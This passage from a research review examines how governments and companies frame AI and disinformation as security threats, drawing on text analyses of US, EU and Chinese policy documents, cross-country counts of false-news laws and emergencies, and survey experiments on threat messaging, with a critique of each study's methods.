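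Selection bias is a problem here too, because these are famous disputes and the news rarely covers an idea that a ministry quietly drops after a lawyer objects. The proposed Australian and Indian powers would not have gone to a security body, and governments may fight harder for powers that soldiers or police want. India's later removal rules also show that blocking a power is not always final.

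## Text analyses: how governments and companies describe AI as a threat

Case histories tend to cover disputes that made the news. Researchers who analyze texts can reduce that bias by choosing a set of documents and reading them all the same way, whether or not new security powers followed. Several have done this for AI, some by counting words and others by close reading.

### Threats and risks in American texts

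Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts by government bodies, scientific groups, independent experts, CNN and The New York Times. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then looked at how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They concluded that officials present AI as a security matter using two "grammars", one of threat and one of risk.

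Describing AI as a threat requires an enemy. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, that enemy is China, which the report mentions 696 times. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly describes AI as a risk, which calls for precautions and involves no particular enemy.

| Share of all codes in the document | Biden's order (2023) | Commission's report (2019) |
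|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.3% | 3.3% |
| Militarization | 1.6% | 10.7% |

Describing AI as a threat tends to support secrecy and measures outside normal politics. For example, a congressional advisory body later proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence before China could. Describing AI as a risk tends to support ordinary regulation, such as the requirement in Biden's order that developers of the largest models report how they trained and tested them. Drug and aircraft makers already follow similar rules.

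The counts only partly support this distinction. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times, a much larger gap than expected given that "risk" was three times as common overall. But "militarization" appeared with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" 11 times, roughly in proportion to their overall frequency. A named adversary is the better marker of the threat grammar, since that code appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

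Some codes reflect a document's subject as well as its attitude. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report the highest militarization score, 43.7 percent, for a briefing on military AI by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. The two documents in the table differ in grammar, but they also come from different kinds of institution, four years apart, under different presidents. The researchers considered whether the president's politics explained the difference but had too few documents to tell.

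Outside government, most scientific groups described a danger to humanity. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classified it as threat grammar, even though it names no enemy, and classified longer statements by an international group of scientists as risk grammar. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells work at an organization concerned with global catastrophic risks, and another reader might have sorted these statements differently.

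### The same words in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, all dated 2023 to 2025. They included the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. For each jurisdiction they built a semantic network, a map of which words appear near one another. A program moved a 15-word window through the texts and scored each pair of words by how much more often they shared a window than chance would predict:

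score = log [ P(both) ÷ (P(first) × P(second)) ] ÷ −log P(both)

Here P is the share of windows that contain a word or a pair of words. The score is 0 for two unrelated words and 1 for two words that always appear together.

For example, the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, appears in 2,294 windows of the Chinese texts, "stability" appears in 135, and both appear in 128. The published scores imply a total of about 6,200 windows, so the two words would appear together in about 50 windows by chance. The actual count is about 2.6 times that, which gives a score of 0.24.

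| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term linked to the most others | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Term with the most influential links | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Term closest to "safety" or *anquan* | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. The EU treats AI as a product that must be certified, the United States treats it as a system that each sector should make reliable, and China treats it as part of how it keeps society stable. If they are right, governments could sign a treaty on "AI safety" without agreeing on what the term means.

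The American result is weak, though. A single use of a word falls into as many as 15 successive windows, and "robustness" occurs in exactly 15 windows of the American texts. "Robustness" and the second-placed word, "reliability", therefore probably appear only once each in the American sample. The EU's link between safety and health is much better supported, because "health" occurs in 975 windows.

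The Chinese result lies in between. "Stability" scores only slightly higher than "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights and interests" (0.225), and every window that contains "rights and interests" also contains *anquan*. A defender of the Chinese government could use the same figures to argue that it connects safety with rights. The second row of the table is better evidence for Guo and Zhang's reading, since the most influential Chinese terms after "generated content" concern labeling and content. These terms describe what an AI system publishes, and few describe how well it works.

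### Terrorists who might use AI

A threat narrative can form before the enemy has done anything. In *The inescapable future of AI-enabled security*, Martini (2026) examined two reports that the UN's counterterrorism center and its crime research institute published together in 2021. The first covered how terrorists might use AI, and the second how agencies in South and Southeast Asia could use AI against terrorists online. Martini coded both reports without setting categories in advance, then interpreted the themes.

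The UN report found no concrete evidence that terrorists intended to use AI, but called it "prudent to assume" that they knew about it. In the report's poll of 27 experts, 44 percent thought it very likely that terrorists would misuse AI, and the other 56 percent thought it somewhat likely. The report also includes ratings of three invented scenarios. A bombing made possible by fake passports scored highest, at 3.8 out of 5, ahead of a cyberattack on a vaccine program and the killing of an activist by a drone swarm.

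Martini argues that such numbers make speculation look like measurement, and that the UN report goes on to present police use of AI as close to a moral duty. The report calls prediction the "Holy Grail" for security forces, but acknowledges that algorithms will probably remain of "very limited value" for predicting what an individual will do, as the base-rate arithmetic would suggest. Its discussion of human rights is mainly about challenges that the authorities "must overcome".

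This criticism of the poll is fair, but it is less persuasive against planning ahead, because counterterrorism agencies have to prepare for some attacks that nobody has tried yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes a middle position. It predicts that terrorists will use ordinary commercial and open-source AI tools, especially for propaganda and recruitment, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If that forecast is correct, the UN report was right that terrorists would take up AI, but its most dramatic scenarios were a poor guide to how they would use it.

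Martini's sample is also very small, and both reports were published before ChatGPT. Martini does not claim that any government changed its practice because of the reports.

### Companies and the race with China

AI companies have used the language of national security to ask for less regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the bargain they offer the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules to move faster than its rival and expects to deal with the consequences once it has won.

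Abiri's best evidence is what companies wrote in March 2025, when the federal government asked for advice on an AI plan. OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, though it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful systems quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic proposed closer cooperation with the government on security, including access to classified intelligence about threats. Together, these proposals would have reduced civilian regulators' authority over AI companies and increased the companies' contact with intelligence agencies.

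Abiri is a law professor arguing for a position, and the article does not analyze a defined set of documents. It shows that leading companies made the argument but does not measure how common it was among everyone who wrote in.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) coded about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI held in 2023 and 2024, and found three recurring ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in line with American values. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, told senators that China's state-driven approach to regulation would seriously harm the public. Senator Chris Coons worried that China wanted AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy.

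Leach gives examples rather than counts, and the paper puts the number of witnesses at 21 in one place and 16 in another, so industry's share of the testimony is uncertain. Leach also believes that senators took these ideas from the industry. Some may have, but the 2019 commission report mentions China 696 times, which suggests that Washington had little need for companies to point out the rivalry.

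### China: one word for safety and security

Coons's claim about Chinese AI has some basis, since China's rules require AI services to respect "core socialist values", and the government classes this requirement under *anquan*.

Engineers who write in English normally use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, signaling more attention to crime and national security. The two names usually have the same Chinese translation. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) offers a rule of thumb for telling safety from security: a system is safe if it does not harm its surroundings, and secure if threats in its surroundings do not harm it.

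Zhao, who teaches at Wuhan University, worries mainly about engineering mistakes. If an attacker installs a false software update that changes how a self-driving car perceives the road, reviewers who see only "an *anquan* problem" may check the car's list of hazards and never ask how the attacker got in. Zhao proposes using a different word, *anbao*, for security.

Zhao points out that Chinese researchers know the difference between the two ideas, and using one word for both does not mean they support censorship. The distinction causes similar trouble in English. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used two AI models to classify 883 AI policy documents, and the models disagreed mainly about which ones concerned "safety and security" and which concerned "national security".

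#### What the official definition includes

The fullest official account of *anquan* in AI is the *AI Safety Governance Framework* from TC260, a national standards committee. The stated purpose of the first version (TC260, 2024) is to prevent and defuse AI safety risks. A second version followed on September 15, 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version in detail.

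The second version covers nearly thirty risks. Some would be familiar to safety researchers anywhere, such as terrorists learning how to make biological weapons or humans losing control of an advanced system. The proposed remedies include keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and building in "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Other risks are social, such as falling demand for workers or emotional dependence on chatbots. The first version warned that AI could disturb the "traditional social order". Both versions also cover "information content risks", a category that includes politically sensitive speech.

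China Daily, a state newspaper, quoted a researcher who said the framework's higher aim was to protect national security, social stability and the long-term continuity of humankind. The American texts usually treated the nation and humanity as competing answers to what needed protection. The Chinese account lists them together, so an official can move from discussing human extinction to discussing public order without appearing to change the subject.

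#### Rules and agencies

The framework is not binding, but China also has binding rules. Sheehan and Singer judge that the main motive for these rules has been control of politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The July 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to file information about their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect core socialist values. Newer standards require labels on AI-generated content.

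*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) uses a Chinese test of AI models with five categories, the first of which is content that violates core socialist values. This category includes promoting terrorism, spreading false information and inciting "subversion of state power". In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, to 11 years in prison for inciting subversion. Training a model to score well in this category therefore makes it less useful to both terrorists and peaceful dissidents.

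The lead agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan and Singer rank above every other Chinese regulator of AI, data and online services. It oversees TC260 and the national computer emergency center, which jointly released the framework. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, annual updates of the framework help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. The CAC is a regulator, not a police force, but the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, co-issued the 2023 measures.

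#### The government's reasons

Chinese officials say they want to develop AI and control its dangers at the same time. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, presents the second framework as a balance between innovation and governance that should also help countries agree on common rules. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must master advanced chips and prepare for AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges".

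This is more than an excuse for censorship. The passages on weapons and loss of control address dangers that many foreign scientists also take seriously, and China has sometimes loosened its rules. Abiri notes that the final 2023 measures dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and its unrealistic demand that AI output be accurate. The government made these concessions to developers but made none to critics, since the measures kept the duty to respect core socialist values.

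The difficulty is at the first step of the four-part test. If the threat is anything that disturbs stability, nobody is clearly excluded from it.

### From words to powers

These researchers have good evidence about who uses which language. None of them has shown that the language caused a government to grant a power, which is much harder to establish. Officials may choose a power first and justify it afterwards. An agency's mandate may also explain both its language and its powers, since a national security commission will write about enemies whatever it recommends.

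The closest link between a text and later rules is in China. Four months after the first framework came out, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of the labeling standards are now in force. Ten days after the second version, TC260 began recruiting organizations to write a standard for grading risks. But China was censoring the internet long before generative AI existed, so the framework probably influenced the technical details of the rules more than the decision to control content.

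In the United States, describing AI as a race with China does not always get a policy enacted. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to beat China. The ban never became law, although both parties spoke of AI as a race. Policies justified by AI's risks can also be short-lived. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office.

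Policy texts can also promise things that governments never do. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), which compares AI strategies from thirteen African countries, warns that such documents often go beyond what a government can carry out in the near term. A better test of cause and effect would follow many proposals, including failed ones, from first draft to final vote and check whether those with more threat language passed more often.

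Even that test would miss some important powers if researchers collected only documents about AI. Argentina's Decree 941, for example, widened the powers of the country's intelligence agency without mentioning AI.

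## Cross-country counts: false-news laws, emergencies and democratic decline

The case histories cover eight countries, too few to show how common capture is. Other researchers have counted laws, arrests and states of emergency in dozens of countries. Their counts show that powers over false information have spread widely, but provide much less evidence about who holds these powers and whom they are used against.

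### How many false-news laws there are

For the Center for International Media Assistance report *Chilling Legislation*, Lim and Bradshaw (2023) searched 178 countries and territories for laws against false or misleading information. They found 105, passed by 78 countries between 2011 and 2022. Only 14 date from the first five years. Governments passed 36 in 2020, when the pandemic began, then 8 in 2021 and 4 in 2022.

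Generative AI had almost nothing to do with this wave, since ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of 2022.

Fines are the most common penalty, followed by prison. Other laws let officials order removals or corrections, or they impose duties such as registering with the government. A few of the 105 laws support media literacy or make platforms more open about how they work, so not all of them are censorship laws.

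The laws often let the government decide what is false. In Singapore, any minister can declare a statement false, and a court considers the question only afterwards. The Center for News, Technology and Innovation, or CNTI (2024), examined 32 pieces of legislation from 2020 to 2023 and concluded that their wording did little to protect fact-based news. Only seven defined "fake news", according to The Rio Times' *Election integrity threatened by global fake news laws*. Fourteen gave the government control over the definition, and the other 18 offered no clear guidance, which in practice also lets officials decide.

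Chesterman (2025) published a newer and larger count in *Lawful but Awful*, covering all 193 UN members back to 1995. The total rose from 45 laws in 2016 to 151 in 2023, and the number of countries with at least one rose from 37 to 102. Chesterman used Lim and Bradshaw's data as one starting point, so the two counts are not independent.

Chesterman also recorded the reasons governments gave for the laws. Many laws contain no stated reason, but among those that do, national security or counterterrorism is the most common. Less free countries tended to legislate first and to give their governments stronger powers. Such laws are now spreading fastest in the group of Western countries, where the number with one rose from 2 to 14 in seven years.

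Laws on health misinformation allow a rough test of the ratchet effect. Their number tripled from 11 in 2019 to 33 in 2020, and governments later repealed at least eight. The ratchet theory predicts such a jump followed by a partial retreat, although this count would miss laws that expired or that police stopped using.

### Arrests

Lim and Bradshaw used figures from the Committee to Protect Journalists to see what happened after the laws passed. They report 22 journalists imprisoned on false-news charges from 2011 to 2015, about 4 a year, and 225 from 2016 to 2022, about 32 a year. If the totals add up annual prison censuses, as the source of the data suggests, a journalist held for three years is counted three times.

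Of the nearly 400 journalists in prison in 2022, 39 faced false-news charges, and the rest were held on other grounds. Iran, for example, often relies on old defamation laws. Malaysia repealed its 2018 false-news act after a change of government, but the authorities still prosecute people for false statements under older laws. A government that switches from other charges to false-news charges may jail no more people than before, even if false-news cases rise sharply.

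Freedom House, an American nonprofit that rates countries' freedoms, tracks arrests for all kinds of online expression. Its *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) covers 72 countries from June 2024 to May 2025 and found that internet freedom had declined in 27 of them. People were arrested or imprisoned for what they said online about social, political or religious topics in at least 57 of the 72 countries, a record, according to Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*. The previous year's figure was 56, according to The Record's *More than two dozen countries have used internet outages to sway elections* (2024).

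This measure cannot rise much further, and it counts a country once whether its police arrest one blogger or a thousand. It also does not separate arrests over AI-made material from arrests over ordinary posts.

Freedom House (2026) paused coverage of 34 countries and kept 38, so its 2026 edition is hard to compare with earlier ones. The edition found a 16th consecutive year of decline. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) includes AI regulation among the pressures it describes. Nobody appears to have published a worldwide count of how often governments use AI rules against critics.

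### States of emergency and democratic decline

A state of emergency lets a president or prime minister bypass some of the normal limits on power. At least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2016, so most emergencies don't end in dictatorship. The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied whether states of emergency make democratic decline more likely.

Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They measured the health of each democracy using ratings by more than 3,000 experts, collected by the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) in Sweden. These ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. They combined the ratings with two sources on declared emergencies, then compared democracies with and without an emergency, adjusting for economic development, inequality and other factors.

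*When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A revised version of the study, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75 percent. Both versions cover the same number of countries and the same years, so the size of the estimate seems to depend a good deal on the method of analysis.

The 75 percent is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of eroding in a normal year, it would have a 3.5 percent chance in a year with an emergency.

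Lührmann and Rooney described their results for general readers in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They wrote that democracy collapsed in 86 percent of cases where a significant decline coincided with an emergency. They gave no matching figure for declines without an emergency, so the 86 percent does not show that emergencies make a decline more likely to end in collapse.

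### Which came first?

Leaders who already plan to seize power may be more likely to declare emergencies. If so, emergencies and democratic decline would be correlated even if the emergencies did no harm. This is usually called reverse causation, although strictly speaking, the leader's plan causes both.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 democracies, 100 are run by leaders who want to seize power. Half of those 100 erode, as do a tenth of the other 900, and each group's rate is the same with or without an emergency. The only other difference is that the would-be autocrats declare emergencies in 40 percent of cases and the other leaders in 10 percent.

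| | Eroded, with an emergency | Eroded, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Leader wants to seize power | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 |
| Other leaders | 9 of 90 | 81 of 810 |
| All | 29 of 130 (22.3%) | 111 of 870 (12.8%) |

The emergencies in this example have no effect on democratic erosion, yet erosion is 75 percent more likely under them, the same figure as in the study.

Adjusting for income and inequality would not remove the problem, because neither measures a leader's intentions. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge the difficulty in their wording. In the first edition, they compare an emergency to a fever, "a potential symptom of a seriously ill democracy" that may also speed up the decay. They are slightly bolder in the second edition's abstract, where they call the result strong evidence that emergencies circumvent democratic processes in ways that "might inspire democratic decline".

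Their explanation is plausible. An emergency gives a leader new powers and a respectable reason for having them. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, used emergency decrees to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. Erdoğan may have wanted to weaken his opponents anyway, but it is hard to see how he could have done so much so quickly by ordinary means. Would-be autocrats need emergencies to expand their powers in this way, but they can also cause them.

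Part of the association may also be true almost by definition. An emergency that suspends press freedom is itself a loss of democracy, and experts who rate the country that year will presumably lower its score.

### The reason for the emergency

A later study, *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the type of threat matters. It used V-Dem ratings for 170 countries from 1960 to 2019 and compared each country with its own average over time. This accounts for lasting differences between countries, but not for the arrival of a new leader with authoritarian plans.

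| Reason for the emergency | Associated change in democratic institutions |
|---|---|
| Armed conflict or mass protest | Negative |
| Terrorist attacks | None found |
| Natural disaster | Mostly positive |

The positive result for disasters is suspiciously large. Declaring an emergency over a disaster was associated with a rise of 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale of electoral democracy, while having at least one disaster in a year was associated with a rise of only 0.013. Something other than the declaration probably explains much of the gap. Rydén and colleagues provide the full results for other kinds of emergency only on request, so readers can't judge the size or certainty of those results.

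The study also does not directly contradict Lührmann and Rooney, because it includes dictatorships, which have more room to improve, and measures small changes as well as serious erosion. But it makes a single figure for all emergencies look less useful. A government that declares an emergency over mass protests is often in political trouble already, so reverse causation is most likely in those cases.

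The lack of an effect for terrorism does not clear counterterrorism powers of blame, because this comparison would miss powers that did not require a declared state of emergency, such as Section 213 of the Patriot Act and Argentina's Decree 941. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a similar case in India, where it says numerous presidential orders amounted to "undeclared rule by executive decree". *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, tentatively concludes that terrorism does more damage by speeding the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics than through emergency powers.

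### Unused laws and vague ones

A count of laws doesn't distinguish between a statute that police use every week and one they have never used. Denmark made it a crime in 2019 to help a foreign state influence public opinion through disinformation, with a maximum sentence of 12 years. Egypt, which passed a press law against "fake news" in 2018, had 19 journalists in jail on false-news charges that year. Each adds one to the total of countries with such laws. Chesterman acknowledges this, describing the study as one of "law in the books". An unused law can still frighten people into silence, but a count of statutes can't show how often that happens.

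Vague laws are also hard to classify. In Chesterman's data, the United States is an early adopter because of Section 230, a 1996 law whose main purpose was to protect platforms from liability for what users post. That law has very little in common with one that jails people for rumors.

To compare the laws' strength, Chesterman gave each country a score of up to 20:

| Who the law covers | Points | What officials can do | Points |
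|---|---|---|---|
| Creators, platforms, media | 1 each | Order corrections | 1 |
| People who knowingly share falsehoods | 2 | Remove content | 2 |
| People who innocently share them | 5 | Impose fines | 3 |
| | | Imprison people | 4 |

A law that only fined people for innocently sharing a falsehood would score 8, while one that imprisoned journalists and the creators of false content would score 6, even though most people would consider prison the harsher penalty. Singapore, China and Syria all get the maximum score, although Singapore's best-known false-news law usually leads to a correction notice with a link to a government website. Different weights would change the ranking, and it is not obvious which weights are right.

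The finding that less free countries legislated first also has a timing problem. Chesterman compared the year of each country's first law with its 2024 Freedom House score. A government that had spent ten years jailing critics under its law would have lowered its own score. Chesterman does not claim that a lack of freedom caused the laws.

Sherstoboeva and Pavlenko try to handle vagueness better by rating the chilling effect of false-news laws as high, medium or low on three main criteria and four additional ones. They applied the scheme to seven jurisdictions in East and Southeast Asia. Such close reading is more informative than a keyword search but would take far longer for 193 countries.

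Keyword searches also miss powers described in other terms, such as those in Argentina's Decree 941. Indonesia is not among Lim and Bradshaw's 78 countries, despite its existing laws on false information.

### What a better dataset would record

Researchers would need to know which threat officials named, which agency gained the power and whom that agency later used it against to find capture across many countries. No published dataset appears to record all three.

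| Source | Threat named | Agency that gained the power | Later targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Bradshaw | No | No | Total of jailed journalists |
| Chesterman | Yes, if the law states a purpose | No | No |
| Freedom House's arrest count | No | No | Whether arrests took place |
| Rydén and colleagues | Yes, the reason for the emergency | No | No |

Other datasets could supply parts of the design. *Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney 2019) coded the formal emergency rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012. The Democratic Erosion project (2024) records individual events, such as attempts to weaken courts. Lim and Bradshaw have called for a global dataset of arrests and prosecutions under false-news laws.

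The most important change would be to collect all proposals, including failed ones, instead of only enacted laws. The new dataset would then include Australia's abandoned misinformation bill as well as Pakistan's cybercrime act. It would also need proposals that officials justified without citing a threat, to compare with the threat-based ones.

For each proposal, researchers could record:

- the threat officials named, who named it first and what evidence they published
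- what the agency could already do, and what it would gain
- whether the proposal passed, by what margin and with what expiry date
- how often the agency used the power each year, and on whom
- whether those people had any connection to the named threat
- whether the power still existed five and ten years later

Two people should code each case independently, and the project should publish how often they disagreed. Disagreement would be useful, because if trained readers can't agree on who counts as part of a threat, the police will have the same trouble.

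The voting margins would help with reverse causation, because researchers could compare powers that narrowly passed with powers that narrowly failed. Both groups of governments wanted the power, so a difference in how they later treated critics would be better evidence that the power itself mattered. Researchers would have to count every arrest for speech, not only arrests under the new law, because police might use the new law to arrest people they would otherwise have arrested under an old one. Close votes are rare, and almost nonexistent in dictatorships, so the results would apply mainly to democracies.

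Secrecy would remain the biggest obstacle. If researchers recorded missing figures as zeros, the most secretive governments would look the most restrained. "Unknown" therefore has to be a separate answer, and it would probably be the most common one for intelligence agencies.

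## Survey experiments: what threat messages do to public opinion

In securitization theory, a threat claim succeeds only if its audience accepts it. Case histories and counts of laws can't show whether a claim changed anyone's mind, but survey experiments can. They randomly assign some people to read a warning and others not to, so the two groups start out alike on average, and a large enough difference in their answers can be attributed to the warning.

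Results are much harder to interpret without random assignment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on surveys taken before and after a discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. The event may well have persuaded them, but they had chosen to attend, some may have given the answer they thought the organizers wanted, and the study had no comparison group of similar people who did not attend.

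### Alarmist and balanced accounts of disinformation

The best evidence that a warning can raise support for restrictive powers is about disinformation in general, not AI. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) describe an experiment with 1,790 Americans from an online panel in May 2022. One group read an article, written to look like journalism, that cited real studies and presented disinformation as a grave danger. Another group read a version that cited the same studies but added research suggesting that online disinformation has limited reach and effects. The control group read nothing.

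All participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. To measure support for restrictions, the researchers asked, for example, whether the government should restrict false information online "even if it limits people from freely publishing or accessing information".

| Difference from the control group, in points | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing disinformation as a problem | +0.17* | −0.81* |
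| Support for restricting speech online | +0.19* | +0.02 |
| Satisfaction with American democracy | −0.19* | 0.00 |
| Accepting election results | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Support for open debate | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Exempting politicians and news organizations from fact checks | −0.16 | −0.05 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The effect on support for restrictions is small, about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). It is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.38. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch registered their predictions in advance, which makes a chance result less likely, but they tested seven outcomes, and two of the alarmist article's three significant effects barely reached significance. If the true effect is 0.19, a replication of the same size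 would detect it only about half the time.

The balanced article made people much less worried about disinformation, but their support for restrictions did not fall. In the control group, people who worried more also supported restrictions more. If worry caused that support, the 0.81-point drop in worry should have lowered it by nearly 0.4 points. Most of the correlation must therefore have another explanation, such as political differences between worried and unworried people. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that alarm may increase demand for protection more readily than reassurance reduces it, but one experiment is not enough to establish this.

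They did not ask about police monitoring, prison sentences or intelligence agencies. Their measure also combines restrictions by the government with restrictions by technology companies, and many people would accept one but not the other.

A larger experiment casts some doubt on the finding about satisfaction with democracy. In *Too Much Alarmism?*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues tested alarmist, balanced and reassuring messages about misinformation on about 2,300 people in each of Austria and the Czech Republic. In their preliminary results, no message affected satisfaction with democracy, but the alarmist one increased perceived threat and polarization compared with the other two. Eberl and colleagues do not list support for speech restrictions among their key outcomes, so their results don't show whether alarm increases it.

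### Warnings about human extinction

Critics of AI safety research often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Except for a control group, participants saw five news headlines with short introductions that described AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harms such as bias, or a benefit. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep them consistent.

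The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise in the third experiment was 0.31, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

The experiments showed little sign that reading about catastrophe distracted people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

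These results show that a few headlines can make an AI catastrophe seem more possible, but they do not show which powers people would accept to prevent one. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI governance in their second experiment, but the article reports results on beliefs about risks and benefits. None of the 19 outcomes they list is about surveillance, policing or military control.

People who read more than headlines may change their views more. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, readers had a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they had become more worried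 about losing control of AI.

Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which may explain part of that change. They did not ask about policy. In their main experiment, a randomized comparison with 718 other participants, describing AI in humanlike terms made little or no difference to people's views.

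A message can also change people's beliefs without moving them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked which were most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. The method suits the researchers' aim of mobilizing the public behind AI regulation, but it ranks messages against one another and does not measure whether any of them changed a participant's opinion of a law.

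### China, the economy and military AI

Experiments on the AI race with China have mostly found small effects or none. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans. Everyone read that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons and other military uses. Three groups then each read a different short article. In the first, a national security official argued that America must stay ahead. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

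Only the article that quoted Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 percent, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The official's appeal did not increase support for military investment, perhaps because the control group had also just read about an arms race. The survey predates ChatGPT, and later randomized tests of the arms-race message are hard to find.

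*Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (Bin Oslan, 2025) came closer to measuring support for surveillance. In October 2023, 3,281 American adults read that China was spying on US citizens and could disrupt power grids with cyberattacks. The text attributed this warning to a Democratic-leaning, Republican-leaning or nonpartisan think tank. Participants then rated six possible restrictions, including more frequent government inspection of social media.

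Support for inspection averaged 4.73 out of 7 among people who read the version with a nonpartisan think tank. Giving the think tank a party label changed support by only about 0.1, which was not statistically significant. Because everyone read about the threat, the experiment can't show whether the threat raised support for inspection. The text also did not mention AI. When the think tank had a party label, Democrats supported inspection more than Republicans, which is some sign that partisanship matters. Bin Oslan suggests that people may accept restrictions more readily when their own party is in power, as the Democrats were then.

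There is less evidence on economic warnings. In *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias randomly assigned 1,310 people in the European Union and the United States to read descriptions of disinformation, job losses or dangers to children online. The descriptions of disinformation and dangers to children influenced conservatives' attitudes to AI regulation more than liberals', though liberals were more supportive overall. The abstract gives no effect sizes and does not mention surveillance.

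Positive messages about AI can also affect policy views. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, a positive message about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025).

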